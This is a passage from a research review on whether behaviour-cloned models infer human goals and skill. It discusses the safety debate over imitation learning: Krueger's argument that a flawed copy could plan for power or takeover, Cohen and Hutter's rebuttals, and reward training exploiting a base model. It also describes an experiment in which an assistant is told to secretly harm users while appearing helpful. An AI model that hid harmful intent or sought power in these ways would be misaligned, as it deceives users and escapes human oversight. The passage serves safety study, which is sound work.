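Another language model scores each prediction from 0 to 1 for similarity to what the person did, and training rewards high scores. LongNAP averaged 0.38 on later recordings of the same people. The same underlying model scored 0.21 after ordinary supervised training on the actions, which is plain behaviour cloning. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a stronger model not trained on these people, scored 0.27 when given relevant examples from their past. All of these scores are low, and only 17% of LongNAP's predictions reached 0.5, the level at which the predicted actions mostly match the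 real ones.

LongNAP had other advantages over the clone besides its explanations. It could search the person's past, and its training rewarded the same score that the researchers used to compare the methods. To isolate the effect of the explanations, Shaikh and colleagues trained a version without them for five of the people. That version averaged 0.30, compared with 0.38 for the full system and 0.20 for the plain clone, so writing explanations accounts for a little under half of the improvement.

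This is good evidence that reasoning about a person helps to predict them, but it isn't clear that the reasoning is about their goals. Many of the explanations describe habits and preferences, such as a tendency to fill in surveys and then check email. Shaikh and colleagues leave open whether the explanations are accurate and whether they reflect how the model reaches its predictions. They could test the second point by replacing an explanation with one that gives the person a different goal and checking whether the predicted actions change to match.

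Results for two participants fit the theory that goal inference matters more when goals vary. One used the phone almost entirely for online surveys, and the plain clone scored 0.40 for that person, close to LongNAP's 0.46. The other looked at houses during the day and social media at night, and the clone scored 0.17 compared with LongNAP's 0.39. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, and a system could learn the second person's routine from the time of day.

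When Shaikh and colleagues trained LongNAP on ten people and tested it on five others, it averaged about 0.26, still above the clone's 0.17. The drop from the main experiment suggests that much of what the system had learned there was specific to one person.

Other recent systems also infer intentions explicitly. *SERUM* (2026) describes a program that processes first-person video, alternating between labelling actions and inferring intentions. For example, if it infers that someone is finding their way to a destination, it relabels "looking at a phone" as "checking map directions". Alternating worked better than labelling actions and intentions independently. In *Act2Intention* (2026), a language model groups a user's recent phone actions by intention and then predicts the next intention. Both systems were designed to infer intentions, so neither shows that a plain clone would learn to do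 so.

### How the evidence compares for skill, goals and alternatives

Alternatives are easiest to study in psychology experiments, because the record often lists every option. In one experiment from Psych-101, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues looked for a simple formula to predict these choices. They started with a formula based on an explanation generated by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, and then looked for choices that Centaur predicted but the formula did not. Their final formula combines the number of favourable ratings with the opinion of the most reliable expert who rated the two products differently, and it fits the choices about as well as Centaur does.

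A good predictor in this task therefore has to compare the two products, at least implicitly, but the formula is so short that this requires little understanding of the person. Centaur's uncertainty also helps predict how long people take to respond. People are generally slower when several options seem about equally likely, and Centaur's probabilities accounted for response times better than those of Llama or the cognitive models. This suggests that Centaur captures which choices people find difficult, but it doesn't show that Centaur represents what they would have chosen with a different goal.

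The evidence on skill from these sources is more mixed. The changes in language models' answers with Professor Smith and with the expertise direction suggest that models use some idea of competence, but neither experiment isolates it. Binz and colleagues list individual differences as a gap in Psych-101, which doesn't systematically include traits such as age that might help predict ability. Centaur would therefore have to infer a participant's ability from their choices. Critics quoted by Science (2025) object that Centaur can recall too many digits and respond faster than any person could. If so, it lacks human limits that a faithful clone should copy. Karvonen's chess network remains much better evidence for skill, because changing its activations changed how well it played.

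The best result on goals here is still the unit that tracks a reviewer's attitude. It emerged in a base model trained without labels, it predicted ratings on another website, and changing it changed the text. But it represents only one kind of aim, with two main values, and reviewers express that aim in almost every sentence. Centaur and LongNAP cover a much wider range of behaviour, but neither has passed a test in which only the goal changes.

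## What the evidence means for the safety of imitating humans

Some researchers argue that imitating humans could produce a dangerous AI, while others argue that it is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Both sides make assumptions about what an imitator learns about human goals and skill, so the evidence on behaviour cloning is relevant to their disagreement.

### A slightly wrong copy of human planning

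Krueger's argument in *Imitation learning considered unsafe* has three steps:

1. A flexible model that favours simple explanations, trained to imitate human decisions, should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, which involves planning.
2. The approximation won't be exactly right.
3. The result may therefore be an AI that plans towards aims no human has. Such a planner would probably pursue sub-goals that help with almost any aim, such as gaining resources, and this could make it dangerous.

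In Krueger's example, an AI that plans without a time limit copies a person who plans only so far ahead. Suppose the person looks 30 days ahead, and every recorded decision had all its effects within a week. A planner with a 30-day horizon and one with an unlimited horizon would make the same choices throughout the recordings and have the same log-loss, but the unlimited planner is simpler to describe. Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit a policy also works for any value of $\gamma$, the weight given to the future, so recordings from one environment can't show how far ahead someone looks unless we already know their reward.

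Krueger also lists three ways the argument could fail. People may base their decisions on information that the model lacks, in which case its solution may look very different from theirs. Small mistakes in the copy may be harmless. Engineers could restrict the model so that it can't learn to plan.

In the comments, one reader saw little danger in human-like planning towards roughly human goals. Krueger answered that the worry is superhuman planning, which is probably simpler to describe. The reader replied that a Bayesian predictor would immediately rule out superhuman planning as an explanation of the recorded behaviour, because a superhuman planner with almost any goal would try to take over the world, and the recorded people did not.

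A rough calculation supports the reply. Suppose the superhuman planner's description is 100 bits shorter than the human-like planner's, so that the superhuman planner starts out $2^{100}$ times as probable. If the superhuman planner gives a person's actual choice a probability of 1%, and the human-like planner gives it 50%, each such choice multiplies the odds in favour of the human-like planner by 50. Eighteen such choices are enough to reverse the initial advantage. But only choices on which the two planners disagree change the odds, and the recordings in the 30-day example contain none.

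Cohen and Hutter add that a predictor has to fit all of its data. They consider it cumbersome to assume that people act like ordinary humans in most contexts and like perfect planners in a few. They expect an advanced learning algorithm to correct a wrong explanation when a small change would improve it.

Krueger called the reader's reply a very good argument but wasn't sure it was decisive, because neural networks don't learn the way a Bayesian predictor does. A network might suddenly learn a general way to plan, and only later learn the limits and rules of thumb that people plan with. Until then, it would be dangerous because it would plan without those human restrictions.

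There is some evidence that networks learn a rough version of something first and refine it later. Shai and colleagues' networks began by tracking hidden processes separately and added corrections afterwards. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found directions in a language model's activations that correspond to character traits such as malice. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of the model's training on text and kept changing as training went on. But Krueger's interval requires the early version to be a more powerful planner than the finished one, and neither study found that. During training, the network's predictions are only scored against recordings, so the interval would matter mainly if engineers stopped training during it and put the network to use.

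Only the first step, in which the network learns how people compare alternatives, depends on inference about the demonstrator. Current evidence only partly supports that step. Leela Chess Zero learned some look-ahead from a search program, but the Maia models didn't learn all the planning that would have helped them predict strong players. Neither result shows a clone planning further ahead than its demonstrators.

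### What an imitator can't rule out

Recorded behaviour can eliminate an explanation only if the recordings contain situations that test it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, examine what follows for new situations. (Hutter is also one of the authors.)

Imagine a rule that says to drive as this person does until the first snowfall, and then do whatever earns the most reward. If it never snows in the recordings, this rule predicts every recorded action exactly as well as a plain description of the driver. An ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every explanation that a computer could run and favours short ones, therefore can't discard it. If the added clause takes $\Delta$ bits to write, the rule keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the plain description. The proof gives

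$$\Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\xi)+d.$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, $U$ is the quantity to be maximised, $E$ is the new event, and $d$ is a small constant. The rule also needs the number $v\xi$, which is its target value multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far.

The formula doesn't include the amount of training data. More data only makes it harder to find a simple event that hasn't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows extremely slowly.

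For a system that only imitates, the risk from any one such rule is tiny. If the clause takes 50 bits to specify, the imitator will follow it at about one in a quadrillion first snowfalls, although there are many possible clauses and their probabilities add up. The risk is greater if engineers then train the imitator with rewards. They commonly limit how much this training changes its behaviour by penalising Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original imitator. But switching completely to the reward-seeking rule adds only about 50 bits of divergence over the system's whole lifetime, however safe the original driver was.

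Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea by training a language model with rewards while keeping it close to Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained to predict text. The trained model exploited Mixtral's tendency to leave some probability on simple behaviour, and the researchers describe the results as bad but not catastrophic.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes a possible remedy, an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. The imitator underestimates the probability of every action and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator. Suppose a driver can only brake or accelerate, and two explanations of the driver's behaviour are still plausible. One gives braking a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.2. The imitator could take the lower figure for each action, so that it brakes with probability 0.2, accelerates with probability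 0.1 and asks with probability 0.7. Its questions rapidly become rarer as it learns. The exact method needs too much computation to run and, like DAgger, it needs a demonstrator who is available to answer.

### Is predicting people harder than being one?

According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the people it copies, and superhuman results from imitation typically come from carrying out human actions faster and more reliably.

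Yudkowsky's 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that predicting text has no such limit. Someone can write a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes, just by multiplying. To predict the first prime from the product, a model has to factor the product. With primes of 100 digits, a model that could do this would reduce its log-loss by more than 200 nats on each entry. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to do this factoring, but the example shows that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

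The essay's other examples are closer to ordinary writing. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, which perhaps no human could have foreseen. An author may spend days on a passage that the model has to predict in a fixed number of computational steps. The model also has to anticipate people's mistakes, which people can make without foreseeing them.

Yudkowsky concludes that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. He also concludes that it would be surprising if the resulting models thought as humans do, because the task is different from, and harder than, being a human.

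A commenter on the essay accepts the first conclusion but disputes the reasoning for the second. The commenter points out that human brains also make predictions, about what the senses will report. Doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly, since people observe things like the output of particle colliders. The difficulty of the perfect task therefore can't explain why models would think differently from people. The differences must come from their data, how they are built, and how they use their limited resources. A model with limited resources would waste them by trying to guess words that someone makes up at random. But the most efficient way to predict a systematic human mistake is often to reproduce the process that causes it.

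Yudkowsky answered that the essay was aimed at people who think a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. The reply's writer agreed that those who think this are wrong.

Another commenter argues that how hard a task is to do perfectly is little evidence about a model that does it imperfectly. The example is a version of rock paper scissors in which players see their opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a policy can win a third of its games with no skill.

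Christiano's comment suggests a way to investigate how models think. We could ask a model to predict the outcome of a news story in two ways: directly, and by predicting what a person would write while reasoning about the outcome step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning.

Yudkowsky's first conclusion is about the loss and doesn't depend on what networks have learned. Skill inference matters for the further claim that a trained predictor will exceed its demonstrators. Some chess networks outplayed the people they learned from, but they did so by removing scattered mistakes, which doesn't require inferring anyone's skill. Researchers haven't shown that adding the skill direction to a chess model can make it play better than the best players in its data.

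*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes using such extrapolation by asking a predictive model about more capable people who might exist in the future. The paper gives no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the people imitated, but output obtained this way could surpass anything by the people in the training data. It would still be limited to what some conceivable human could do. This would work only if the model had learned something like the scale of ability that Sutskever suggested, and there is still little evidence for that.

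It is less clear whether models think like people. The gains from LongNAP's written explanations and from adding search to chess models fit the reply's suggestion that a limited predictor can benefit from human-like steps. But researchers supplied those steps, so the results don't show that a network would learn to take them internally from ordinary prediction training.

### Cohen and Hutter's case for safety

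Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An advanced imitator should imitate humans well, and an AI that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of any human.

One critic objects that nobody has taken total control because nobody has been able to, and that some people would take it if they suddenly could. On this view, imitators are safe because they won't be powerful enough, whatever their motives. A defender of the paper answers that people usually gain power gradually, so a good imitator would too, and that many other imitators would constrain it.

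The critic's objection shows where the argument depends on skill. Recordings of people combine human goals with human ability. If a model were asked to predict a person with vastly greater ability, the recordings wouldn't determine how that person would use that ability. The argument is strongest for a model that copies people's goals and, like the chess clones, stays within the human range of ability.

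The argument doesn't require the model to infer goals. A large table of human habits would be just as safe, as long as it stayed accurate. But accuracy on recordings doesn't guarantee accuracy in new situations, as the driver who always turned towards the bakery showed. A clone that hasn't learned why people act may go wrong in those situations, though this is far more likely to cause an ordinary accident than an attempt to take over the world.

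Cohen and Hutter devote much of their paper to answering the claim that a good predictor must itself pursue goals. According to one version, which they trace to a 2008 post by Yudkowsky, prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention, and some part of the network would make these decisions with the goal of predicting accurately. That part might then try to gain control of the world's resources, since this helps with most goals.

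Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would need beliefs about the effects of its choices. Its choices have only ever visibly changed the rest of the calculation, so the simplest belief is that they do nothing else. The network may contain a lot of information about the Earth, because it has to predict people who live there. But to believe that its choices could affect the Earth, the part would also need an account of how each choice would change one particular computer and, through it, the outside world. That account would add complexity without improving any prediction.

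A second version of the argument is that a model able to simulate people planning must itself be able to plan, and would use that ability for its own ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine has to receive a goal, a list of available actions and a description of their effects. Suppose such a routine works out which emails someone would send to have computers manufactured. The computers get made only if something sends the emails, and the predictor uses the plan only to help determine what the person will do next.

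This answer is weaker for a clone that acts. If engineers connect its output to an email account, that output carries out the next step of whatever plan the clone attributes to the demonstrator. The danger depends on how closely that plan resembles a human one, which is Krueger's question.

Cohen and Hutter also consider a part of the network that imitates people during training so that it can pursue its own aim later. Until then, its only useful decision would be to allow the imitation. A fixed "yes" would work equally well, so they expect training to gradually remove the part. They acknowledge that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture.

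Experiments on cloning hardly test these answers. The probes and interventions give evidence that networks model other agents but not that a network has its own goal, which researchers didn't design them to find.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on language models. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs simulated characters, and only the characters have goals. At the other, the model has alien goals and merely plays the assistant. They are unsure which is closer to the truth, but they note that assistant models given text outside a conversation usually continue it much as they would have before assistant training, which is some evidence against the second view.

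### Knowing what people value and valuing it

Cohen and Hutter argue that a system trained to maximise reward could work out what we want and still choose its actions by a different standard. They are responding to a common reason for optimism, that an AI clever enough to take over the world would surely be clever enough to work out what we want. Predicting people well might therefore teach a model what they value without making it value the same things.

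A model knows about a goal if it represents the goal and its predictions depend on that representation. It has the goal if the goal guides its own actions, even when it isn't predicting someone who shares it. A detective, for example, can predict what a thief will do without wanting to steal. But if a policy acts by carrying out its own predictions, knowing about a goal can produce the same behaviour as having it. A policy cloned from a getaway driver will drive the getaway car even if it only knows about the driver's goal.

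The hope depends first on goal inference, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to tell a value from its opposite. Still, Amram (2026) found in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* that language models can pick up subtle signs of an intention. Amram gave an assistant a hidden instruction saying that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpful, harmless and honest. The assistant then answered everyday moral dilemmas, such as what to do after receiving too much change, and Amram filtered out any answers that revealed the secret.

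Amram then used the base model from which the assistant had been made, and calculated how probable it found each answer $x$ after two different introductions. One introduction, $A$, described an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, and the other, $B$, described an ordinary assistant. The score for a set of answers was

$$\sum_i\big[\log P(x_i\mid A)-\log P(x_i\mid B)\big].$$

This is the evidence we would use in Bayes' rule to decide between the two kinds of author. With 30 answers from each source, the secretly harmful assistant received the higher score 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Amram asked the assistant model which instruction had produced each answer, the figure was 36%. The base model therefore contained information that the assistant didn't use when asked directly.

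The base model also distinguished the harmful assistant from one that secretly wished to be the user's closest friend (88%), so it wasn't only detecting that there was a secret. But Amram supplied the possible intentions in words, and choosing between them is much easier than working out an unknown intention. The answers also came from instructed models rather than people, and the differences between them may be stylistic rather than connected with harm.

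Other experiments suggest that a model can learn about a trait or preference without adopting it. Marks and colleagues wrote texts in which a user offers two tasks and tosses a coin to choose between them. In one example, heads meant solving a dice problem, which the assistant Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. Claude continued the text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model behind Claude typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. The preference evidently affected predictions only after later training. However, the researchers chose the tasks according to Claude's preferences, so they could have missed a preference found only in the base model.

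Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a malice direction early in training, and adding it to the finished assistant's activations still made the assistant more malicious. Later training had mostly reduced how often the assistant expressed malice, without removing the representation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports similar continuity for good traits. When researchers steered two base models along a direction that identifies the assistant, the models tended to write from the viewpoint of helpful kinds of people.

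A model can also adopt traits it has learned about in others. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models further on third-person stories about human characters, and the characters' traits appeared in the assistant. Some were arbitrary habits, such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger. The stories contained no direct evidence about the assistant, so learning to predict the characters was apparently enough to change it.

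Current evidence suggests that prediction teaches models something about human values, but not that they will adopt the right ones. People disagree about values, and many who wrote the training text had bad aims. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that an assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may inherit values that nobody intended it to have.
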